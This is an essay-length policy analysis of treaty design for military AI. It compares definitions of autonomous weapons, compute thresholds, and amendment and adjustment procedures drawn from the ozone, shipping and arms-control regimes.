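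BIS's threshold of 4,800 TPP has lasted even though the field it described kept changing, because officials now use it to mark any chip good enough to train a large model. This works only while the restricted chips stay useful and sellers accept that the limit will cover more and more of what they make.

The closest historical parallel to training compute may be plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts 8 kilograms as the "significant quantity" from which a country might make a bomb. The American government has since disclosed that 4 kilograms is enough, and critics of the agency argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could manage with as little as 1. Better methods have made amounts below the limit dangerous, just as they do for AI models. But the amount of plutonium needed fell at most eightfold over half a century, and physics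 prevents it from falling much further. By Epoch AI's best guess, the compute needed for a given ability falls eightfold in 11 months, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Whether a numerical limit keeps its meaning depends on how quickly the harm obtainable from one measured unit can change, and on whether states can get the same advantage from something outside the definition. The harm from a kiloton does not change, the harm from a kilogram of plutonium changes slowly and within limits, and the harm from a training operation may change tenfold in a year. The older limits were easier to get around by using something outside the definition than their reputation suggests, and a limit on training compute is even easier to get around this way.

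A treaty on autonomous weapons could still contain numerical limits that keep their meaning. The elements that the CCW experts adopted in September include limits on the area and duration of an operation, and negotiators could attach figures to them. A limit in hours would lose some of its meaning as drones get faster and search more ground in an hour. A limit in square kilometers would lose less, because better software doesn't change how many people live in an area. But neither figure identifies an autonomous weapon, so negotiators would first have to define one by what it does.

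## Defining military AI by what it does or what it is for

A definition without numbers has no threshold for better chips or training methods to exceed. But negotiators can easily write assumptions about today's technology into its wording. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban can avoid this by specifying a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. They contrast the 1899 ban on gas projectiles with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

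### Gas projectiles and blinding lasers

In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of chlorine cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. They fired no projectiles, so Lamberth and Scharre consider the attack technically allowable.

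The German army had already found a way around the words "sole object". At Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914, its artillery fired shells that contained shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading the chemical was not their only purpose. Both the technical detail and the test of intent in the 1899 declaration therefore had gaps.

Better wording might not have kept gas out of the First World War. The Hague rules of 1907 also prohibited poison, and many lawyers thought the attack at Ypres broke them. By 1916 both sides were firing gas shells that the 1899 declaration clearly covered. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the wartime use of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivered them. It already covered the first nerve agent when German chemists discovered it in 1936, although governments later argued about whether it covered tear gas.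 The 1925 wording, which contains no test of intent, lasted because it was broad.

The laser ban is better evidence for Lamberth and Scharre's argument. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer cannot escape it by adding a second use. It does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident while serving another purpose, such as disabling enemy optical equipment. Several armed forces now have lasers that can burn through a drone and could also blind a person. A power limit set in 1995 would have prohibited these weapons or needed repeated increases. The actual ban does not cover them, because nobody designed them to blind people.

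Governments also gave up little by accepting the ban. The Pentagon canceled a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, and a Chinese company had advertised a blinding laser for export earlier that year, but no army depended on such weapons. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states will restrict it. Blinding lasers might therefore have disappeared just as completely if the ban had been badly worded.

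Some early rules failed without anyone exploiting a gap in their wording. Before 1914, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply, but a submarine on the surface was an easy target even for a lightly armed merchant ship. The rule was clear about what submarines could do, but hardly any navy could follow it without putting its submarines in danger.

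The conventions on chemical and biological weapons contain the broadest tests of intent, which lawyers call the *general-purpose criterion*. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention applies a similar test to germs and toxins. Inspectors can often infer intent from quantity, because no hospital or factory needs a ton of nerve agent. They can't do this with general AI models. Developers train these models to be useful for almost everything, and as Lamberth and Scharre point out, this also produces abilities that could help with cyber or biological attacks. A hospital and a cyber unit can use the same model, and the only sign of hostile intent may be a few typed instructions.

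### Four definitions of an autonomous weapon

The CCW's expert group considered and rejected a test of intent for autonomous weapons. Paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report sets out what the group calls a working characterization. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The table compares this characterization with the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and with the ICRC's 2021 definition. The last column gives the features China listed in 2022 for autonomous weapons it would consider unacceptable.

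| | CCW expert group | US directive | ICRC | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Weapons and other components "operating together" | A weapon system | A weapon system | A weapon with enough explosive or other means to kill |
| What it does | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target | Can select and engage targets | Selects targets and applies force to them | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets |
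| Human role | No intervention by a person operating it | No further intervention by an operator after activation | No intervention after activation | No intervention or control during the whole task, and no way to stop it |
| Effect | Loss of life | Not specified | Any use of force | Death |
| Learning | Not required | Not required | Not required | Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations |

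The word "capable" settled the argument over intent. India had wanted "designed to" instead of "can", and China had proposed covering only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China's delegate argued that a device for marking or lighting up targets should not count merely because it could kill someone in extreme circumstances. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, replied that armies often find new uses for old weapons. The United Nations' transcript of the August 31 debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his example of the 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun, which proved to be a very effective antitank weapon. According to another United Nations transcript, he stated for the record before the group adopted the report that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters.

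China's word "primarily" would have made a large difference, because the maker of a drone that destroys tanks could claim to have designed it primarily to destroy vehicles, even though it usually kills their crews. Negotiators had the same argument over land mines. The CCW's revised protocol of 1996 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it. Governments left "primarily" out of the Mine Ban Convention a year later, since a state could have used the word to justify keeping a mine that had a second purpose.

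### "Select", "engage" and "without intervention"

If a soldier orders a drone to attack any tank it finds within a certain area, then under paragraph 25 the drone selects the target, because the soldier has only described a category. Suppose instead that the soldier has identified a particular column of tanks and the drone may hit any of them. In den Bosch explained that the soldier has then determined a "specific group of targets", so the drone falls outside the definition even though it chooses the individual tank.

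Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose every target in the group. The chair answered that this would make "group" superfluous. Mexico proposed removing "group", for the same reason as Bangladesh. An army that wants to keep its weapons outside the definition now has an incentive to describe its targets as large groups, and nobody has agreed on how large a group can be before it becomes a category.

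Ireland pointed out that an operator's original judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. An hour later, a column of military trucks may have left and a bus may have taken its place. In den Bosch proposed that people should also determine the moment of engagement. Britain objected that nobody sets the exact moment for mines, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) or even some precision-guided weapons. Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes. Both delegations worried that a rule about future weapons would cover much of what armed forces already own.

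The US directive also excludes weapons that engage only targets or "specific target groups" chosen by an operator, which it calls semi-autonomous. But this exclusion depends on whether a weapon is *intended* to engage only those targets, while paragraph 25 is based on what the weapon is *capable* of. A missile that could pick its own target, but whose crew is trained to use it only against a target an operator has chosen, could be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the CCW group's text.

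The dispute over "engage" was about whether the definition should mention lethal force. The CCW group's December draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), referred only to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Several governments later insisted on a reference to lethal force. Panama asked whether the definition would then exclude a weapon that cost a civilian a limb but not their life. In den Bosch said the group needed the reference to reach consensus. The final text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and a sub-paragraph keeps a lethal system within the definition even when a particular attack kills nobody.

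The group also shortened the phrase about human intervention. The December draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Paragraph 25 refers only to intervention by "a human being operating the system". That probably still means intervention in those three tasks, but a government could argue that an operator who launches a drone and watches it on a screen has intervened. The US wording leaves less room for this argument because it covers weapons that need no "further intervention" once active, and expressly includes those that a supervisor can override.

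Sari points out that paragraph 25 may instead cover too much. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", so a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not count if the battery could fire without it. Paragraph 25 uses a looser phrase, "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and whichever weapon is closest may fire, in a combination that nobody planned. Any part that *could* contribute might then count as part of a weapon, and a government might have to review its legality as it would a weapon's. The chair, however, considered the two phrases equivalent.

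### Definitions that no existing weapon meets

China's list is much narrower than the other three definitions. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the list covers only weapons that are lethal, act without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves to do more than people expect. No army is known to have such a weapon, and few commanders would want one. A manufacturer could exempt a weapon from the definition by adding an off switch.

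Britain used to have a definition with the same effect. In doctrine first published in 2011, its defense ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher level intent and direction", which no machine of the time could do. The government could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them, regardless of what its missiles could do after launch. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticized the definition for differing from those of other governments.

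A ban based on China's list would probably never apply to any weapon, because it would cover only weapons with all five listed features, and a designer could avoid it by changing any one of them. The ban on blinding lasers applies to any weapon with the one prohibited function. There is still a reasonable case for a narrow ban, since states find it easier to give up weapons they do not yet have, which is partly why the laser ban worked. China's policy also extends beyond its list, calling for different treatment of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time.

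### The same definitions applied to four systems

The results below are readings of the wording. No court or treaty body has ruled on any of them.

| System | CCW expert group | US directive | ICRC | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Probably covered | Covered, but exempt from extra review | Covered | Not covered |
| Drone that follows its pilot's chosen target after losing its radio link | Not covered, unless it can also choose another target | Not covered, if intended only for chosen targets | Not covered | Not covered |
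| Software that recommends targets for quick human approval | Not covered by itself | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General AI agent in a cyber operation | Probably not covered, unless it can kill | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, uses radar to detect incoming missiles and can fire at them without a command from its crew. It normally targets objects but can kill people. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft during an exercise, and the two crew members ejected. Czechia asked the CCW group not to automatically include such defensive systems. The US directive counts them as autonomous but exempts them from its special review by senior officials if a person supervises them and they defend a crewed ship against objects. A broad definition doesn't have to lead to a ban, because negotiators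 can decide separately what a covered weapon may do. France said that a weapon outside the definition still has to comply with the laws of war.

The drone in the second row resembles the Ukrainian drones that stay on a target after jamming cuts off their pilots. Small changes to its software could make it fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones used AI to identify their targets and killed at least two soldiers. People had chosen the area, where "we know everything will be dead", according to the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. They had not chosen the targets, so the attack would fit every definition in the table except, most likely, China's. Nobody on the ground could have distinguished these drones from ones that follow a target chosen by a pilot.

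Target-recommendation software falls outside all four definitions because a person approves each attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. Software used this way may influence more deaths than a fully autonomous drone. Australia told the CCW group that it did not understand the text as covering decision-support software, and most definitions of autonomy could include such software only if they were broadened to cover more than autonomy.

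It is unclear whether the AI agent counts as a weapon. The models that broke into Britain's simulated network chose their own routes and tools, which fits the ordinary meaning of "select". But the US directive exempts cyber capabilities, and the ICRC's definition refers to applying force. Under paragraph 25, an agent might count if it could shut down a hospital's power and so kill patients. States have never agreed whether computer code can be a weapon, and an agent built on a general model is not clearly a weapon until someone gives it a target.

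### From defining the weapon to defining control

Functional wording has lasted well so far. The Pentagon first defined an autonomous weapon in November 2012, when neural networks had only just begun to outperform older methods of image recognition. When it revised the directive in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress in AI, it kept the definition almost word for word. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) still sees a need for an update, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In Geneva, Bulgaria praised paragraph 25 for not depending on any particular technology. At the preparatory talks in September, In den Bosch said the group had wanted wording that would "withstand the test of time" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

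Once a definition covers a weapon, governments still have to decide how much human control it needs. Campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could exercise when launching a weapon without controlling it afterwards. A March 2026 draft quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) combined the two ideas as "context appropriate human judgment and control". An officer could not tell from any of these phrases whether 20 seconds is enough time to exercise that judgment or control.

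The September report lists specific measures for human control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had urged the group to keep the detail in an earlier draft. But governments disagreed at once about how much the report's wording requires. Turkey stated that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A week after the group adopted the report, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes. If each state sets its own standard, nearly all can comply without changing anything.

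Other agreements can have the same uncertainty. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon reportedly bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes the department's policy, so it could change what the contract prohibits without amending the contract.

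A vague standard of control can also weaken over time. As attacks become faster, commanders may come to regard ten seconds of review as appropriate, and later five, so the treaty would offer less protection even though its wording had not changed. Negotiators could prevent this by setting a minimum review time, but that would be another numerical limit, and software could undermine it by giving officers more targets to check at once.

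### Checking software that can change overnight

Functional definitions also make violations hard to prove, since a state can update a weapon's software after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre consider several remedies. Inspectors could install devices that report any change to the software. But armed forces also update software for ordinary reasons, and an update on the eve of a war could look like a violation and worsen the crisis. A manufacturer could instead build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. That would prevent cheating by update, but it would also prevent repairs and improvements, which armies in Ukraine make within weeks.

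The word "capable" adds to the difficulty. A remotely piloted drone with a good camera and a small computer may need only a software download to choose its own targets. If governments count that potential, the definition will cover nearly every modern drone. If they count only the installed software, a weapon that is legal when inspected can become illegal overnight. Paragraph 25 does not settle which reading is right.

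Investigators might have more success checking attacks than weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided. A state would give an international body a short code calculated from each record. The code would reveal nothing about the record's contents but would later show whether anyone had altered them. Investigators could then ask for the record of a suspicious attack. The method wouldn't stop a government from leaving an attack out of its records, and soldiers would need to keep good records during a war. It would at least test whether a person made the decision, which is what the definition is about.

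### Limiting what outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest another way around the software problem. States could limit a weapon's size, weight, endurance or payload, which are easy to see and hard to change, and allow any software inside it. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could prohibit all small armed drones, including those piloted by humans. Cold War negotiators took the same approach to missiles.

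Such a ban would keep its meaning as AI improved, and a photograph of a small drone carrying a bomb could be enough to prove a violation. It would also remove the danger from autonomous swarms, but armies would have to give up one of their most useful weapons. Ukraine produced more than two million drones in 2024, by its government's count, and small ones with human pilots have become central to its defense. They are cheap enough for a poorer country to use in place of artillery, and their cameras can let pilots see who would be killed before they strike.

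The ban would also need a definition of "small", probably a weight limit, and manufacturers could build drones slightly above it. Anyone can turn a civilian drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade, so a country could rearm quickly even if inspectors counted its military drones. Larger autonomous weapons, such as ships and aircraft, would remain legal. States might have accepted such a ban before 2022, when few armies relied on small drones, but it's hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia accepting one now.

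Rules about visible behavior would be easier to verify. For instance, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states agree on how autonomous warships should act near other vessels and how they should signal before using force. Other navies could see whether a ship followed these rules without knowing anything about its software. This would work best in peacetime encounters at sea, but a software update could still change the ship's behavior when it mattered most.

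In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording taken from the land-mine treaties, and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. That excludes objects whose use can change, such as a bus that may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. The ship's gun would remain legal as long as it fired only at missiles and other military objects, but the drones at Bakhmut would not if they were targeting people. This rule would probably last longer than a general standard of human control, because the difference between a person and a tank does not depend on how good the software is.

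The CCW group left both restrictions out of its September report. In December, after the review conference declined to start treaty negotiations, Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Verification would still be difficult, since changing the target list of a drone that recognizes tanks can make it recognize people. But an attack on people walking across a field leaves evidence of what the weapon was targeting, evidence that is usually missing in disputes over "appropriate" judgment.

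## Agreements designed to be adjusted

A treaty's purpose can stay fixed while its numbers change. Many supporters of limits on training compute accept that any figure will become outdated and say governments should plan to revise it. Governments already revise ship safety rules and limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, usually without asking every legislature to ratify the new figures.

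### The ozone treaty's two speeds

Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and some related chemicals. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. To regulate a new chemical, the parties have to amend the protocol, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. But Article 2 lets them use a quicker procedure, called an adjustment, to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed.

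The secretariat sends the parties each proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. At first, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties, so neither group can impose a change on the other. An adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends formal notice.

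In December 1995 the parties used this procedure to lower a cap on HCFCs, which many companies were using in place of CFCs. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed the percentage of earlier CFC use in the cap from "Three point one" to "Two point eight". The change took effect on August 5, 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*.

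At each of three meetings in the 1990s, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The dates for the first two sets of adjustments come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
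| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) |

In 1987 developed countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Through later adjustments, they agreed in 1990 to stop by 2000 and in 1992 to stop by 1996. The parties have never had to use the two-thirds vote, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

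However, an adjustment can't add a chemical to the list. When the parties decided in 2016 to limit HFCs, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, they needed an amendment, which took effect in 2019. Most of BIS's changes to its chip limits would also have required amendments under the Montreal rules. Raising the 4,800 TPP threshold might have counted as an adjustment, but measuring something new would not have. An AI treaty would therefore need a quick way to change what it measures as well as the threshold, which is a much bigger power for governments to give up.

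### Changes that bind unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, tried ordinary amendments first. Governments adopted amendments to their 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties to enter into force, and IMO's *Conventions* records that none ever received enough acceptances. An amendment could fail with little opposition, because doing nothing had the same effect as objecting.

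In 1974, governments adopted a new convention that treats silence as acceptance instead of refusal. For most of the technical annexes, a change now counts as accepted after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO's safety committee can shorten the wait to one year. Changes generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, IMO members adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002 and applied them from July 2004.

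Under this system a state can usually exempt itself by objecting. Similarly, under another maritime convention, quoted in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a change takes effect after 15 months but doesn't bind governments that reject it. Such exemptions are tolerable in shipping because a ship that ignores the common standard may have trouble in foreign ports, but an army that opted out of a tighter limit on military AI would have no such trouble.

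Even these procedures are slow compared with AI progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer could make a permitted training run about five to seven times as effective in the eight to ten months that a Montreal adjustment takes, and 32 to 100 times as effective in the IMO's 18 to 24 months.

The IMO's latest dispute also suggests that acceptance by silence works only for changes that most members will tolerate. In April 2025 members approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which combines a fuel standard for ships with a price on their emissions. They planned to put it into an annex that they can amend by silence, but they had to adopt it first. In October 2025, under heavy American pressure, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone that decision for a year.

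Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) again put off a decision on the Net-Zero Framework on December 4, 2026. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the United States, Saudi Arabia and several other countries oppose mandatory carbon pricing, while the European Union and some Pacific island states support it. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) adds that several delegations questioned whether members could use MARPOL Annex VI for compulsory payments. Most countries backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Members are now discussing a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes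 as weaker. They hope to bring it into force in 2029, two years later than first planned.

Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote. Members still have to write guidelines and set up certification, and he argued that they would do this badly if they were divided. His point is fair, and it would apply more strongly to an AI treaty, whose members would have to let one another's inspectors into their data centers.

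### Why chemicals and ships, but seldom weapons

A country that cheats on a stricter CFC limit saves a little money on refrigerators but gains no military advantage over its neighbors. With weapons, a government has to worry about losing a war to a rival that cheats or that benefits more from the new limit, so it wants a say in every change, even those that look technical.

Companies also had reasons to support the ozone and shipping rules. Chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, and in March 1988 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The ozone treaty's members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Shipowners prefer one set of rules because their ships call at ports in many countries. AI companies might similarly prefer one worldwide rule to dozens of national ones, but armed forces have no comparable reason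 to want their limits to change automatically.

Legislatures object too, at least in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was a political commitment that American courts could not enforce. The court reasoned partly that enforcing it might mean Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body. Senators would probably raise the same concern about an AI limit that foreign officials could change, although the treaty expressly makes adjustments binding and the methyl bromide decision was not an adjustment.

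States have accepted quick changes to arms treaties when little was at stake, as with the chemical schedules and New START's technical annexes. Shipping states, by contrast, began to resist quick changes as arms negotiators do once the Net-Zero Framework threatened to cost them a lot of money. A treaty's subject seems to matter less than how much a powerful member could lose from each revision, which for military AI would often be a great deal.

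### Who could change the numbers in draft AI agreements

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want states to halt progress toward AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits would apply to armed forces as well as companies:

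- No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing one.
- Developers need approval for any training above 10^22 FLOP.
- Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility. Counting memory as well as speed would make it harder to repeat what Nvidia did with the H20.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and appoint a director-general for four years. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could change any of these limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and each member would have a veto. The council could also amend the main text by consensus. Other member states could recommend amendments but would not get a vote, and would meet every three years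 to review the agreement.

In principle, this is far faster than any procedure in arms control. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule also protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the rule makes them equally hard to tighten, and while training efficiency improves, a veto on any change favors whoever wants looser rules. Suppose the director-general cut the main limit to 10^23 FLOP after researchers found a more efficient training method. If either the United States or China objected, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later, and developers could use the new method with up to that much compute.

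The draft protects against this mainly by restricting research into better training methods, so that its compute limits need changing less often. Technical staff would also test models trained within the limits to see whether they were still low enough. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Other proposals give the decision to different people. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a compute limit that member states would review in Geneva at least once a year. These reviews would be at least five times as frequent as the CCW's review conferences, but diplomats would still have to agree on each change.

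In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues (2025) proposed a compute threshold that would trigger audits but would not ban anything by itself. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would examine the models above it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that governments would pause development when these institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Scientists could make that judgment in weeks, without waiting for a conference. But they work for governments, and an institute whose country was ahead in AI might be pressured to find the risk acceptable.

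The proposals also start from very different compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which set a limit. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest, 10^24 FLOP, while the two loosest would ban training only above 10^27, a thousand times higher. If training efficiency improves at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, three years of progress would close that gap, and a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today could take 10^24 by the end of 2029. The starting limit may therefore matter less than whether anyone can lower it in time.

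### A limit that falls every year

Negotiators could write the reductions into the treaty at the start. The limit would then fall on a set date each year unless the parties agreed to stop it, so a veto could no longer preserve an outdated number. If the limit starts at *L* and falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years it is

L / g^t

If training becomes *r* times as efficient each year, a run at that limit is worth

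(r / g)^t

times as much as a run at the original limit on the first day. The formula works perfectly only if *r* equals *g*.

If a limit of 10^24 FLOP were divided by six each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for recent efficiency gains, it would be about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP after five years. The table compares this with a limit that stays at 10^24 FLOP.

| Actual yearly efficiency gain | Value of a run at the fixed limit after 5 years | Value of a run at the falling limit after 5 years |
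|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | × 170 | ÷ 45 |
| 6-fold | × 7,800 | × 1 |
| 10-fold | × 100,000 | × 13 |
| 50-fold | × 310 million | × 40,000 |

The falling limit does much better than the fixed one at every rate in the table. Even if efficiency improves tenfold a year, faster than the formula assumes, permitted runs become only 13 times as powerful by the fifth year, compared with 100,000 times under the fixed limit. If efficiency improves more slowly than the formula assumes, the treaty becomes stricter than intended. By the fifth year, developers could build only models that would have taken a forty-fifth of the permitted compute at the start. Companies would have good reason to complain, but a limit that is too strict is less dangerous than one that is too loose.

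The parties could limit both errors by measuring efficiency each year and correcting the next reduction, so that a wrong guess would last one year. If the actual rate were tenfold, a permitted run would gain a factor of about 1.7 in that year. But researchers can't yet measure the rate well, and a treaty that stopped most large training runs would leave them with fewer new models to measure.

A more basic problem with the example is that the formula, while keeping the limit meaningful, soon makes it too small to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Running at full speed, they would take about 117 days to exceed the original limit of 10^24 FLOP. By the third year they could exceed the reduced limit in 13 hours, and by the fifth in 22 minutes.

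### Limits relative to the most capable systems

A threshold can also move without a formula if it depends on the leading models. A rule might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one. The threshold would rise whenever a developer trained a new largest model, and governments would not have to meet to revise it.

This keeps too many ordinary models from passing the threshold, but it also lets dangerous ones fall below it. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, today's largest model would fall below the threshold after about 17 months, though its abilities would be unchanged. By then, at Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 4% of the compute. A relative threshold suits a rule for whoever is leading, such as a duty to warn other governments before training a new model, but it would be a poor way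 to keep a particular military ability out of use.

Governments would also have to know what the leading system is. A company or army that hid its best model could hold down everyone's threshold or escape attention. Rivals would worry about their relative positions too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A treaty that slowed both countries by the same proportion would keep China second, but American senators would be unlikely to approve one that slowed only the leader.

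### Expiry dates

Governments can force a renegotiation by letting an agreement expire. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier arms and environmental regimes and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization would work out when it is safe to relax them.

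An expiry date is easy to verify and easy for a government to accept, since it knows when its obligation will end. But developers may spend the last year preparing to start large training runs the day after the agreement expires, and companies know when to lobby against renewal. The agreement also ends by default if the parties are on bad terms. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. By contrast, members of the NPT had agreed in 1968 to decide after 25 years whether to keep the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

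The length of the term would be hard to choose. By Epoch AI's best guess, a two-year treaty with a fixed compute limit would still allow a hundredfold gain before it expired. Yet the CCW parties needed three years just to produce a set of elements. With short terms, negotiators would be in talks almost constantly, and no limits would apply whenever they missed a deadline.

Finke would also let a state leave early with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data center so far. That would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires 12 months' notice and would make a departing state give up or disable its large groups of chips. Few governments would agree to those terms, but with only four months' notice, the remaining members would have little time to prepare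 for a rival that left to race them.

### A framework first, protocols later

In a framework convention, governments agree on general aims and a way of working, then add specific obligations in later protocols. The Montreal Protocol was added to the Vienna Convention in this way. Governments adopted the convention in March 1985 and the protocol two and a half years later, after scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

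Several authors want the same for AI. Under the proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, governments would quickly adopt shared principles, then protocols on the most urgent issues, including one on public safety and security. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. Members would then have something to carry out even if the later protocols never came. In 2024 members of the Council of Europe and several other countries completed a framework convention on AI, but they excluded national defense from it.

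The CCW also works this way and has five protocols, according to Løvold. It gives governments a place to negotiate but can't make them agree. Each new protocol needs its own talks and ratifications, so a framework can cover a new kind of weapon every few years at best. That is too slow to keep a compute limit up to date, unless one of the protocols has its own faster procedure.

### Would states sign up to future numbers?

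Governments dislike promising to obey limits they have not seen. Finke expects this concern about sovereignty to keep states out of an agreement that lets a council of experts decide when to relax its limits, because a government might weigh the risks differently from the experts.

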